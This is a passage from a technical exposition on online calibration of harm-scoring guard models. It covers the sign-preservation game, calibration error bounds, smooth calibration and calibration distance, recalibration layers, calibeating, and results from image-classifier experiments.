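Qiao and Valiant reduced this contest to a board game, the sign-preservation game, and Dagan and colleagues later changed its rules so that players can reuse cells. The board is a row of cells that start empty, each representing a range of probabilities. With four cells, the ranges are 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. There are two players, the pointer, who represents the adversary and wants many signs on the board at the end, and the labeler, who represents the scorer and wants few. Each round has three steps.

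1. The pointer chooses an empty cell or ends the game.
2. The labeler may remove any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right.
3. The labeler puts a plus or a minus in the chosen cell.

A plus means that harm has been too frequent for the scores in that range. The scorer must correct this by giving the same scores to cases that are less likely to be harmful, which it can do only when the adversary moves to a lower probability. A choice further left therefore lets the labeler remove the plus. A minus means that harm has been too rare, and a choice further right lets the labeler remove the minus.

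Suppose the labeler always places a plus. The pointer chooses cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, never moves left, and finishes with four signs. The labeler does better by always placing a minus in cells 1 and 3 and a plus in cells 2 and 4:

| Last cell chosen | Other signs that can remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | minus in cell 3 |
| 2 | minus in cell 3 |
| 3 | plus in cell 2 |
| 4 | plus in cell 2 |

The board then never holds more than two signs. For instance, after the pointer chooses cells 2 and 3, the board holds a plus in cell 2 and a minus in cell 3. Choosing cell 4 removes the minus and adds a plus in cell 4. Cell 3 is free again, but choosing it removes the plus in cell 4.

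The pointer can always get two signs by starting in cell 2, then moving right if the labeler places a plus and left if it places a minus. Exactly two signs therefore survive on four cells when both players play their best.

The calibration error depends on how the number of remaining signs grows with the length of the board. Labeling the cells alternately minus and plus stops working well on a long board, because a pointer who visits all the plus cells from left to right fills half of it. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy for the labeler that leaves at most about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs after $n$ rounds on $n$ cells, for some small positive $\varepsilon$.

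The labeler's strategy splits the board in half and runs a copy of itself on each half. If the pointer keeps switching between the halves, each switch removes signs from the other half. If the pointer visits one half much more often, the bound follows from the unequal numbers of visits. The difficult case is when the pointer fills the left half and then moves to the right half for good. The pointer's first move there removes every minus on the left, so the labeler can place more minuses than usual, and it starts favouring them on the right. Each doubling of the board then multiplies the number of surviving signs by slightly less than two.

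The pointer also has strategies that preserve many signs. On 255 cells, it can start in the middle, then move right after a plus and left after a minus, each time choosing the middle of the remaining cells. All eight signs survive after eight rounds. Qiao and Valiant apply this strategy recursively. On $255^k$ cells and in $8^k$ rounds, at least $4.5^k$ signs survive, which leads to their exponent of 0.528.

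### From surviving signs to calibration error

The adversary turns the game into an attack by using a good pointer's strategy to choose cells. For each chosen cell, it produces a long run of cases, each harmful with a probability in the middle of that cell's range. The cell's sign records whether the scores in that range ended up too low or too high.

Suppose there are $n$ cells and each stretch has $n^2$ cases. If the scorer is honest, chance leaves an error of about $n$ in each stretch. If it moves its scores one cell away to avoid this, each score is wrong by about $1/n$, which also adds up to about $n$ over the stretch. In both cases, the error remains if the sign survives. With $n$ stretches, there are $T=n^3$ cases in total. If a constant fraction of the signs survived, the total error would be about $n\times n=n^2=T^{2/3}$. For a million cases, there would be 100 cells, stretches of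 10,000 cases, and an error of about 100 for each surviving sign.

In general, if a pointer can make $n^\beta$ signs survive $n^\alpha$ rounds, Dagan and colleagues obtain a calibration error of at least

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\alpha+2)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A proof that $\alpha=\beta=1$ is possible would have confirmed the old exponent of 2/3, but their strategy for the labeler rules it out. Their best lower bound is $T^{0.54389}$. An oblivious adversary achieves it, so someone who never sees a score can force an error of this size in the abstract game.

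A scorer can also use the game to decide how to correct its past errors. In the proof by Dagan and colleagues, the scorer knows the probability of harm in each round, as in Hart's argument. Suppose more than 45% of the cases scored 0.45 have been harmful, and the current case is harmful with probability 0.40. The scorer announces 0.45, which reduces the old error by 0.05 on average. If no old error is worth correcting, the scorer uses the labeler's strategy to choose a sign for the current cell. It then announces a score slightly below the true probability for a plus and slightly above it for a minus. These small deliberate errors build up in directions that later cases are likely to reverse. The calibration error is then roughly the number of surviving signs times the error allowed per sign, plus chance errors that stay small because the scorer uses few different scores.

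### Existence proofs and usable algorithms

The scorer just described requires the adversary's probabilities, which no real scorer has. Dagan and colleagues remove this requirement with the minimax theorem. Their proof therefore shows that a suitable scorer exists but does not provide a practical way to run it. They bound its error by $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$ but give no value for $\varepsilon$.

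Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, replaces the unknown probability with an estimate, which the procedure of Dagan and colleagues then treats as the true probability. An outer layer, based on the same approachability theorem as Foster's proof, corrects for the difference between estimates and outcomes. The resulting algorithm is explicit and runs in polynomial time, of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. For a million cases that is about $2\times10^{22}$ steps, or more than 600,000 years at a billion steps a second. Zhang's error bound also contains a factor of $\log_2 T$, which is about 20 for a million cases and outweighs the gain from the smaller exponent.

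In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, Eric Dai and Maxwell Fishelson give the first explicit exponent below 2/3. They simplify the labeler's strategy from four phases to two, which makes it feasible to search for good parameters by computer, and they lose less when converting the game into a scorer. Their strategy leaves at most about $n^{0.00825}t^{0.95746}$ signs after $t$ rounds on $n$ cells. The two exponents add up to about 0.0343 less than 1. With $\varepsilon$ standing for this shortfall, the calibration error is at most of order

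$$T^{\frac{2+\varepsilon}{3+2\varepsilon}}=T^{0.662942288}.$$

This result again relies on the minimax theorem, so it is an existence proof.

| Result | Rate | At $T$ = 1,000,000 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster's algorithm | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | fast algorithm |
| Dagan and colleagues | slightly below $T^{2/3}$ | no explicit figure | existence proof |
| Zhang | slightly below $T^{2/3}$ | no explicit figure | algorithm, too slow to use |
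| Dai and Fishelson | $T^{0.662942288}$ | about 9,500 | existence proof |
| Dagan and colleagues | $T^{0.54389}$ | about 1,830 | lower bound |
| Qiao and Valiant | $T^{0.528}$ | about 1,470 | lower bound |
| Fair coins | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | lower bound |

Ignoring constants, the best rate for a million cases therefore lies between about 1,830 and 9,500. No rate below 10,000 is available to operators today. The constants matter more than the difference between 10,000 and 9,500, since the bound for Foster's algorithm with 100 buckets is actually 15,000. With equal constants, the new exponent would halve the error relative to the old one only after about $10^{81}$ cases.

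The gap below 9,500 matters more, because it determines how many labels a scorer might need. At the rate $T^{2/3}$, an average calibration error of 0.01 requires about a million labelled cases. Nobody knows whether a scorer can reach $T^{0.54389}$, but one that did would need only about 24,000.

### Measures that tolerate small changes

As the earlier example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 showed, ordinary calibration error can jump when scores barely change, even if the changes are unrelated to the outcomes. Suppose a scorer gives 0.5 to each of a million cases, half of which are harmful. The calibration error is zero. If a different amount, less than a millionth, is then added to each score, every case has its own score. Each score differs from its single outcome by about 0.5, so the calibration error rises to about 500,000.

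The *smooth calibration error* avoids this by limiting how abruptly a test may distinguish between scores:

$$\text{smooth calibration error}=\sup_f\sum_{t=1}^T f(p_t)(y_t-p_t).$$

Here $f$ ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1 that change by at most $|u-v|$ between scores $u$ and $v$. Without the limit on change, the formula would give the ordinary calibration error, because $f$ could match the sign of the error at each score separately. Vovk's tents are smooth tests once their height is scaled down to make them less steep.

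*Calibration distance* is the smallest total change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight:

$$\text{calibration distance}=\min_q\sum_{t=1}^T|p_t-q_t|,$$

where $q$ ranges over all sequences of scores that are perfectly calibrated for the outcomes that occurred. In the example with a million slightly altered scores, moving them all back to 0.5 costs less than 1, so the distance is below 1. The smooth calibration error is below 2.

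Both measures also penalize large errors less. In the earlier example of ten cases, none of the five scored 0.2 and four of the five scored 0.6 were harmful, and the calibration error was 2. Swapping the scores of one harmless case at 0.2 and one harmful case at 0.6 makes the scores perfectly calibrated, because one in five cases at 0.2 is then harmful, and so are three in five at 0.6. The swap changes the scores by a total of 0.8, so the calibration distance is at most 0.8. The smooth calibration error is only 0.4, because the errors are −1 at 0.2 and +1 at 0.6, and the weights a smooth test gives to those two scores can differ by at most 0.4.

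Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, prove that the calibration distance, the smallest total change that would make the scores perfectly calibrated, never exceeds the ordinary calibration error. Replacing each score with the frequency of harm among the cases that received it makes the scores perfectly calibrated, and the total change equals the calibration error. Other changes that achieve perfect calibration may be smaller.

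Finding the smallest change directly would mean searching a huge number of ways to group the cases. Qiao and Zheng instead estimate the distance in polynomial time to within an error of order $\sqrt T$. They use a relaxed version, the *lower calibration distance*, in which part of a case may move to one score and part to another. Earlier work had shown that this version is always between half and twice the smooth calibration error.

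Measurement is harder if the cases are a sample from a fixed distribution. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) studies a stricter version of the distance, the upper distance, and shows that estimating it to better than a quadratic factor needs a number of samples that depends on how many different scores the classifier uses. Such a gap can be large. For sequences, the bound that Qiao and Zheng quote allows an average distance of up to 0.04 when the average lower distance is 0.0001.

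Gopalan and Hu say a measure of calibration should preserve the practical benefits of calibration, be easy to estimate, tolerate small changes in the scores and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. They judge that the smooth calibration error does the first three, while the ordinary calibration error does only the first.

### A scorer without randomness

Qiao and Zheng proved that a scorer can keep the expected calibration distance to order $\sqrt T$, but their scorer is the solution of a game whose size is doubly exponential in $T$. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, found a simple replacement called Almost-One-Step-Ahead. It uses the scores $0, 1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$ and keeps a ledger with one balance for each score, equal to the total of scores minus outcomes over the cases entered under that score.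 In each round the scorer does the following.

1. It finds two neighbouring scores such that the lower one has a balance of zero or less and the upper one has a balance of zero or more.
2. It announces the lower score. (The upper one would do equally well.)
3. Once it learns the outcome, it enters the case in the ledger under whichever of the two scores is closer to that outcome.

Suitable neighbours always exist because, as in Foster's algorithm, the balance at score 0 can never be positive and the balance at score 1 can never be negative.

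Suppose $m=10$, the balance at 0.3 is −0.5 and the balance at 0.4 is +0.2. The scorer announces 0.3. If the case is harmless, it is recorded under 0.3, and the balance there rises by 0.3 to −0.2. If the case is harmful, it is recorded under 0.4, although the scorer announced 0.3, and the balance there falls by 0.6 to −0.4. Each new entry moves a balance towards or past zero by at most 1, so no balance ever exceeds 1 in absolute value.

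The ledger therefore describes an imaginary scorer with a calibration error of at most $m+1$. No real scorer could announce these scores, because they depend on the outcome, but the announced score is never more than $1/m$ away from the one in the ledger. Over $T$ cases the two sequences differ by at most $T/m$ in total, which gives

$$\text{calibration distance}\;\le\;\frac{T}{m}+m+1.$$

With $m=\sqrt T$ the bound is $2\sqrt T+1$. For a million cases this is 2,001, or about 0.002 per case. The bound holds with certainty for every sequence of outcomes, even if the adversary knows each score in advance.

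This scorer announces a single score and chooses the favourable neighbour only in its internal records, whereas the scorer of Gupta and Ramdas announces both neighbours.

This result holds only under the weaker measure. Because the scores are predictable, the Oakes–Dawid adversary can still force an ordinary calibration error of at least 500,000 in a million rounds. The guarantee is only that changing the scores by a total of at most 2,001 would make them calibrated in hindsight.

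### Why the smooth error cannot fall below $\sqrt T$

Qiao and Zheng found that even when the cases are fair coin tosses, the weaker measures need not grow as $\sqrt T$. Suppose that after 40,000 tosses scored at 0.5 there are 100 more harmful cases than expected. The scorer announces 0.51 for the next 10,000 cases, which on average produces an error of −100 at that score. Because the scores are only 0.01 apart, the two errors together add at most $100\times0.01=1$ to a smooth test. The new cases also bring chance errors, but these are smaller, and the scorer can repair them in the same way over shorter and shorter stretches. Against fair coins, this keeps the calibration distance to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$. For a million cases that is about 50, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$.

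Qiao and Zheng could force an error of order $T^{1/3}$ by tossing fair coins until the distance was large enough and then repeating one outcome. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Kaixuan Ji and Quanquan Gu raise this to $\sqrt T$, which matches the upper bound. Their adversary keeps track of the residual $S$, the total of outcomes minus scores so far. In each round it makes the case harmful with probability

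$$q=\frac12+\frac{S}{4r},\qquad r=\frac{\sqrt T}{3}.$$

Once the residual reaches $r$ in size, the adversary makes all remaining cases harmful if $S$ is positive and harmless if $S$ is negative, so the residual can't shrink.

For a million cases, $r$ is about 333. If the residual is +100, the next case is harmful with probability 0.575. To bring the residual down, the scorer must announce more than 0.575, whereas 0.51 was enough against fair coins, so its deliberate overestimates occur at high scores. When the residual is negative, the probability of harm is below one half, and the deliberate underestimates occur at low scores. The smooth test $f(u)=1/2-u$ is negative at high scores and positive at low ones, so it detects both.

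A short calculation shows why the scorer can't escape. If it announces $p$, the expected increase in $S^2$ is at least $q(1-q)+2S(q-p)$. The expected gain of the test is

$$\Bigl(\frac12-p\Bigr)(q-p)=(q-p)^2-\frac{S}{4r}(q-p).$$

If we multiply the increase in $S^2$ by $1/(8r)$ and add it to the gain of the test, the terms with $S(q-p)$ cancel, and the sum is at least $q(1-q)/(8r)$ in every round before the freeze. Since $q$ stays between 1/4 and 3/4, the sums over all rounds total at least order $T/r$, or $\sqrt T$, if the adversary never freezes. Either the residual or the gain of the test must therefore become large. If the adversary freezes, the residual alone guarantees a smooth calibration error of at least $r$.

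Ji and Gu prove that the expected smooth calibration error is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$, which is about 58 for a million cases. The calibration distance is at least half that, about 29. Almost-One-Step-Ahead guarantees a distance of at most 2,001 for the same number of cases. Together, the bounds settle the growth rate but leave the constant open. An oblivious adversary can force the same error. It needs to know the algorithm but doesn't need to observe its scores, because it simulates the game before the first round using the average of the scores the scorer might announce.

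### From a predictable score back to ordinary calibration

Foster and Hart describe the choice as a trade in which a scorer accepts a weaker form of calibration in return for forecasts that can be known in advance. A provider can publish a predictable score before anyone acts on it, and auditors who know the algorithm and the history can recompute it. How much the weaker measure protects someone who acts on the score is a separate question.

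Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, show how to recover ordinary calibration from a predictable score by rounding it at random. If a forecaster publishes 0.8606, someone who wants a calibrated score with two decimals rounds it to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 with probability 0.94, so that the rounded score equals the published one on average.

The method works because random rounding turns smooth tests into separate scores. The probability of rounding a published score $p$ to a grid value $v$ is a tent function $w_v(p)$, which is 1 at $v$ and falls to 0 at the neighbouring grid values. The expected error at $v$ is then

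$$\sum_t w_v(p_t)(y_t-v)=\sum_t w_v(p_t)(y_t-p_t)+\sum_t w_v(p_t)(p_t-v).$$

The first sum on the right is a smooth test of the published scores, so it stays small if the smooth calibration error is small. The second comes from rounding and shrinks as the grid gets finer. Kakade and Foster conclude that the average calibration error eventually falls below the width of the grid.

Going through smooth calibration loses some accuracy. With a grid of $m$ steps, the tents have slope $m$, so the first sums can together reach about $m$ times the smooth calibration error, and rounding adds at most about $T/m$. If the smooth calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$, the best choice is $m=T^{1/4}$, which gives an estimated ordinary calibration error of order $T^{3/4}$. For a million cases, that is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for the rate of Foster's algorithm. An operator who needs only a calibrated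 score for internal use therefore gets a better guarantee from Foster's algorithm.

Random rounding is more useful when many people rely on one published score. Each person can choose a grid and round the score privately, and the provider doesn't have to change anything. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* calls this combination of a published score and private rounding almost deterministic, because an adversary who knows the published score knows the rounded score to within one grid step.

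## Adding the guarantee to an existing classifier

Foster's bucket algorithm keeps its scores calibrated without using any features of the cases. An operator who already has a classifier that uses those features, the *base classifier*, can add such an algorithm as a *recalibration layer*, which turns the classifier's raw scores into calibrated ones. The difficulty is correcting the scores without losing the information they contain about individual cases.

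### Calibration and sharpness

As the earlier example of alternating outcomes showed, a constant score of 0.5 can be calibrated without separating harmful cases from harmless ones. Such a score lacks *sharpness*. A scorer is sharp if cases with the same score mostly have the same outcome.

The *Brier score* measures both properties together. It is the average squared gap between score and outcome, so lower is better. If $n_v$ cases receive the score $v$ and a fraction $f_v$ of them turn out harmful, the Brier score splits into two parts:

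$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(p_t-y_t)^2=\underbrace{\sum_v\frac{n_v}{T}(v-f_v)^2}_{\text{calibration part}}+\underbrace{\sum_v\frac{n_v}{T}f_v(1-f_v)}_{\text{refinement part}}$$

Among cases with score $v$, each harmful case has squared error $(1-v)^2$ and each harmless one has $v^2$. If a fraction $f_v$ of these cases are harmful, their average squared error is $(v-f_v)^2+f_v(1-f_v)$. The second term, the refinement part, measures how much outcomes vary among cases with the same score, so it is low for a sharp scorer.

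Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the split with alternating outcomes.

| Scores when outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, … | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores 0.25 and 0.75 are badly calibrated, yet their Brier score is a quarter of the constant scorer's because they separate the cases perfectly. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration, which a forecaster can achieve without knowing anything about the weather.

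The refinement part of the Brier score depends on how a scorer groups the cases, not on the score it gives each group. It is therefore the lowest Brier score that anyone could reach in hindsight by giving each group a new score. Splitting a group in two can lower this minimum but never raise it. A recalibration layer that keeps the classifier's groups can remove at most the calibration part.

Brier scores are easy to misread when harm is rare. If 2 percent of responses are harmful, a scorer that gives every response 0.02 doesn't separate harmful responses from harmless ones at all, yet its Brier score is only 0.0196, all of which is refinement.

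### One calibrator for each range of raw scores

Volodymyr Kuleshov and Stefano Ermon introduced the problem of *online recalibration* in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*. Their recalibration layer needs only the classifier's raw score, so it works with any classifier. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and starts a separate online calibrator, such as Foster's algorithm, for each one. Each round then has four steps.

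1. The base classifier gives the case a raw score.
2. The layer finds the interval that contains the raw score.
3. The calibrator for that interval draws a score, and the layer outputs it.
4. When the outcome arrives, the layer passes it to the same calibrator. The others don't change.

Suppose 60 percent of the cases with raw scores between 0.9 and 1 are harmful, and 5 percent of the cases with raw scores between 0.1 and 0.2 are. The calibrator for the first interval will settle near 0.6 and the calibrator for the second near 0.05. Neither uses the content of the cases, but sorting the cases into intervals preserves most of the information in the raw score.

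The combined layer's calibration error is at most the sum of the calibrators' errors. If several calibrators output 0.35, the layer's gap at 0.35 is the sum of their gaps, some of which may cancel.

The layer's error bound is looser than a single calibrator's because each of its calibrators gets fewer cases. If a million cases fall evenly into ten intervals, each calibrator gets 100,000, and Foster's algorithm keeps its error below about 3,230. The layer's bound is ten times that, about 32,300, or 0.032 per case, compared with 0.015 for one calibrator that handles all the cases.

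The layer also stays nearly as accurate as the base classifier. Within one interval the raw scores are almost equal, so the base classifier does about as well there as a constant score would. The best constant for a group of cases is its frequency of harm, and a calibrated score matches that frequency, so a calibrated scorer does at least as well as any constant. Kuleshov and Ermon prove that for any $\varepsilon$ the operator can set up the layer so that, for every sequence of cases and outcomes, with probability one, the average calibration error in the long run is at most $\varepsilon$ and the average loss exceeds the base classifier's by at most $\varepsilon$.

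### Which loss functions allow recalibration

This guarantee requires a *proper* loss, meaning one that a scorer who knows the true probability minimizes on average by reporting it. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both proper, but logarithmic loss becomes infinite if a case scored 0 turns out to be harmful, so the guarantee covers it only when the scores stay away from 0 and 1.

Absolute error is not proper. Kuleshov and Ermon use the repeating outcomes 0, 0, 1 to show what goes wrong. A calibrated scorer that sees no pattern has to answer 1/3, for an average absolute error of

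$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac13+\tfrac13\times\tfrac23=\tfrac49\approx0.44.$$

If a third of the outcomes are 1, a base classifier that always answers 0 has an absolute error of only 0.33, and any layer that calibrates it will increase that error. Under squared error, the constant 1/3 does better, at 0.22 compared with 0.33 for the constant 0. Kuleshov and Ermon prove that every loss that isn't proper has this problem, even in ordinary recalibration on a fixed data set. Absolute error would be an especially poor choice for content moderation, because harm is rare and the constant score with the lowest absolute error is therefore 0.

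### Tests of online recalibration

In a simulation by Kuleshov and Ermon, the outcomes were fair coin tosses, and the base classifier gave 0.7 to each case with outcome 1 and 0.3 to each case with outcome 0. These scores separated the two outcomes perfectly but were not calibrated. The layer and an ordinary calibrator without access to the raw scores both reached a low calibration error after about 300 cases. The ordinary calibrator predicted 0.5 every time, for a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the raw scores. The layer learned to map 0.3 to 0 and 0.7 to 1, so its squared error fell towards zero.

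They also applied the layer to a question-answering system, using 641 training questions and then 276 test questions in a single pass. The system's own probabilities were poorly calibrated below 0.9. The layer's probabilities were better calibrated, and its squared error stayed close to the system's.

The largest data set contained the genomes of 3,443 people, of whom 1,963 had type 1 diabetes. The base classifier learned from one patient at a time, and its raw scores were well calibrated only between 0.4 and 0.6. By the end of the data, the layer's scores were almost perfectly calibrated, and their squared error was within 0.01 of the base classifier's. Neither real data set involved an adversary, and more than half of the people in the genetic data had the disease, so these tests provide little evidence about how well the layer works when harm is rare and an adversary chooses the cases.

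### Calibeating

For each new case, a simpler layer reports how often harm occurred among past cases with the same raw score, without using the calibrators. Foster and Hart call the result *calibeating*, because the layer beats the base classifier's Brier score by roughly that score's calibration component.

Suppose a guard model scores 1,000 responses at 0.9 and 600 of them are harmful. The Brier score on these cases is

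$$0.6\times(1-0.9)^2+0.4\times0.9^2=0.33.$$

Of this, $(0.9-0.6)^2=0.09$ is calibration and $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ is refinement. Replacing every 0.9 by 0.6 would lower the Brier score by 0.09, to 0.24.

Nobody knows the figure of 0.6 until the end, so the layer has to use the past frequency, which may be far off at first. Foster and Hart show that this costs little. For the $n$ cases with a given raw score, let $\bar y_i$ be the frequency of harm among the first $i$. Then

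$$\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\bar y_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl(1-\frac1i\Bigr)(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2.$$

The left side is the loss of someone who knew the final frequency from the start. The layer's loss is the right side without the factors $1-1/i$, so the $i$-th case adds at most $1/i$ to the difference between the two losses. Over $n$ cases, the difference is at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, which is at most $\ln n+1$. In the example, this bound is 7.9 over 1,000 cases, or 0.008 per case, so the Brier score falls by at least 0.082 instead of 0.09.

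For a base classifier with $k$ different raw scores, the bound over $T$ cases is

$$\text{Brier score of the layer}\;\le\;\text{refinement part of the base classifier}+\frac{k(\ln T+1)}{T}.$$

With 100 raw scores and a million cases, the last term is about 0.0015. Adding one imaginary case that counts as half harmful cuts this term to a quarter of its size. After 3 harmful cases out of 9, for example, the layer then reports 3.5/10 instead of 3/9. Foster and Hart prove that no method can guarantee an extra loss that shrinks faster than $\ln T/T$.

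This layer uses no randomness, and its bound holds with certainty for every sequence of raw scores and outcomes, even if the adversary can compute each score in advance. The bound also doesn't require the frequency of harm at a given raw score to converge. However, it is relative to a single corrected value for the whole sequence. If the cases scored 0.9 were all harmful last year and are all harmless this year, the past frequency will stay too high for a long time.

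Despite its name, calibeating doesn't make the layer's own scores calibrated. Suppose the base classifier gives every case the same raw score and the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The layer then scores each case with the past frequency of harm. After an even number of cases, that score is exactly 0.5 and the next case is harmless. After an odd number, it is 0, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on, and the next case is harmful. The Brier score approaches 0.25, as guaranteed, but the average calibration error approaches 0.5 because cases with the same score all have the same outcome. Rounding to a coarse grid wouldn't generally fix this, because the scores would still be predictable and the Oakes–Dawid adversary could contradict each of them.

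Foster and Hart also obtain calibration by running a separate randomising calibrator for each raw score. This is essentially the design of Kuleshov and Ermon's online recalibration, but with a stronger guarantee: the loss is not much above the refinement part of the base classifier's loss, rather than not much above the whole of it. With calibration added, the extra loss per case shrinks only as $T^{-2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of $\ln T/T$. For a million cases these rates are 0.0001 and 0.000014, ignoring constants and the number of raw scores.

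### Fitting a curve before calibeating

A layer that treats each raw score separately can be slow to learn, because an outcome at 0.9 has no effect on how it adjusts cases at 0.8. *Platt scaling* uses all the labelled cases to fit a single S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. One common form adjusts the log-odds with a slope and a shift. (Temperature scaling, which developers also apply to guard models, adjusts only the slope.) A shift that divides all odds by six turns 0.9 into 0.6, 0.5 into 0.14 and 0.1 into 0.02. Fitting a single curve needs much less data if the classifier is overconfident in a similar way at every score. If it is overconfident at 0.9 and correct at 0.1, a two-parameter curve may be unable to fix the error at 0.9 without adding error at other scores.

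Ordinary Platt scaling fits a curve once and relies on future cases resembling the old ones. Online Platt scaling updates the curve as outcomes arrive, but an adversary can still produce outcomes that no such curve fits. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) therefore added calibeating to online Platt scaling. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this addition as a robustness layer that guarantees calibration against an adversary while preserving predictive performance.

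When calibeating is applied on top of a fitted curve, the curve might turn a raw score of 0.93 into 0.62, and calibeating would then correct the 0.62 using the record of cases with similar fitted scores. If the curve fits well, this correction will be small. The calibration guarantee requires the randomised form of calibeating, because forecasts based on past frequencies alone can be badly calibrated.

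### Calibeating as regret minimisation

By 2023 an operator could choose between plain calibeating, which has a fast rate, and a calibrated layer, which has a slower rate. Two papers from 2026 narrow the gap between these rates.

Chen and colleagues, writing in March, observe that the refinement part is the loss of the best fixed score for each raw score, chosen in hindsight. Competing with the best fixed choice in hindsight is regret minimisation, the standard problem of online learning. Any algorithm for that problem therefore becomes a calibeating layer if the operator runs a separate copy for each raw score. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that calibeating is at least as hard as regret minimisation.

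The rates for the extra loss come from the existing literature. With $k$ raw scores and $T$ cases, the total extra loss is of order $k\log T$ for squared error and logarithmic loss. For an arbitrary bounded proper loss it is of order $\sqrt{kT}$, and no algorithm does better in the worst case. With ten raw scores and a million cases, $\sqrt{kT}$ is about 3,200, or 0.003 per case.

The same approach helps an operator with several guard models. Foster and Hart's simplest method keeps a record for every combination of raw scores. Three guard models with ten possible scores each have 1,000 combinations, so the allowance for a million cases is about 0.015. Chen and colleagues instead calibeat each model separately and then use a standard algorithm to combine the three corrected scores. For $N$ models the total extra loss is of order $\log N+k\log T$, which in this example is about 0.00014 per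 case, ignoring constants. However, this method's guarantee is only relative to the best single model, whereas keeping a record for every combination can also exploit patterns that don't show up in any single model's scores, such as harm being common only where two models disagree.

To add calibration, Chen and colleagues mix a calibeating layer with a calibrator and shift the weight between them as their losses accumulate. They deliberately favor the calibeating layer, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that layer's by at most a constant, apart from a small rounding error, but may exceed the calibrator's by about $\sqrt T$. The extra loss in the calibeating guarantee therefore still grows as $k\log T$, whereas in Foster and Hart's calibrated version it grew as $T^{1/3}$.

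This weakens the calibration guarantee. The calibration part, summed over all cases, grows as $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{1/3}$. The average calibration error is at most the square root of the calibration part per case, so it shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/3}$. For a million cases, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.01. Chen and colleagues left open whether one algorithm could achieve the better rate for both. For simplicity, they also assumed an oblivious adversary, so their theorems don't cover a user who adapts to past scores.

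### The optimal rate for recalibration

Hu, Tian and Yang settled how many cases online recalibration needs when the adversary is adaptive in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (July 2026). They require an average calibration error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$ above the base classifier's. By their account, the method of Kuleshov and Ermon needs about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ cases, and the 2024 method of Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Hu, Tian and Yang's algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the three methods need $10^{16}$, $10^8$ and $10^6$ cases.

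The algorithm tracks its calibration error and its extra loss, and gives each a weight. In every round it finds two neighbouring scores, and a probability for choosing between them, that keep the weighted sum small whichever outcome occurs. All the weight starts on the extra loss, which helps to keep it within the tighter limit of $\varepsilon^2$. The result covers proper losses that change gradually with the score, which include squared error but not logarithmic loss.

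No algorithm can improve on $\varepsilon^{-3}$ by more than a constant factor. Hu and colleagues prove this with a base classifier whose raw scores cycle through a fine grid between 1/4 and 3/4, where each case is harmful with probability exactly equal to its score. Passing on the raw scores adds no loss, but the chance errors at the many different scores add up. To cancel them, the layer would have to announce scores that differ from the true probabilities, and the limit on extra loss prevents it from doing this enough.

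The improvements on Foster's $T^{2/3}$ rate rely on cover-ups, in which the scorer repairs old errors with deliberately inaccurate scores. An operator who wants a calibrated layer that also stays this close to a good classifier can't use cover-ups, so $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate for the calibration error.

Hu and colleagues then combine their algorithm with calibeating. They replace each raw score with the past frequency of harm among cases with that score, then recalibrate the result. With up to about $1/\varepsilon$ different raw scores, the recalibrated scores have an average calibration error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$ above the refinement part. This again takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, up to logarithmic factors, while earlier methods needed about $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

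They present this as the answer to the question Chen and colleagues left open, and it does answer that question for a base classifier with about $T^{1/3}$ different scores. If that number instead stays fixed as $T$ grows, their bound on the total extra loss still grows as $T^{1/3}$, while Chen and colleagues' bound grows only as $\log T$. The question of getting the better rate for both seems to remain open for such a classifier.

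Calibeating requires a limited number of different raw scores, so an operator whose guard model outputs long decimals has to round them first. If every case had its own raw score, each group would contain one case and the refinement part would be zero. No scorer could come close to zero when the outcomes are coin tosses.

### Tests on image classifiers

Hu and colleagues tested the layers on a neural network that distinguishes cats from dogs. They replayed 2,000 test images 100 times in random order and, from the halfway point, flipped each label with probability 0.2, so the network's scores became too confident. In a second test, with 100 classes, they replayed 10,000 images 100 times and treated the network's top probability as a score for its answer being right. Their theory doesn't strictly apply to this test, because they had to convert the corrected score back into probabilities for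 all 100 classes.

| Method | Cats and dogs: average calibration error | 100 classes: average calibration error | 100 classes: Brier score | 100 classes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.154 | 0.233 | 0.559 | 65.5% |
| Calibeating | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.515 | 62.1% |
| Recalibration | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.553 | 64.4% |
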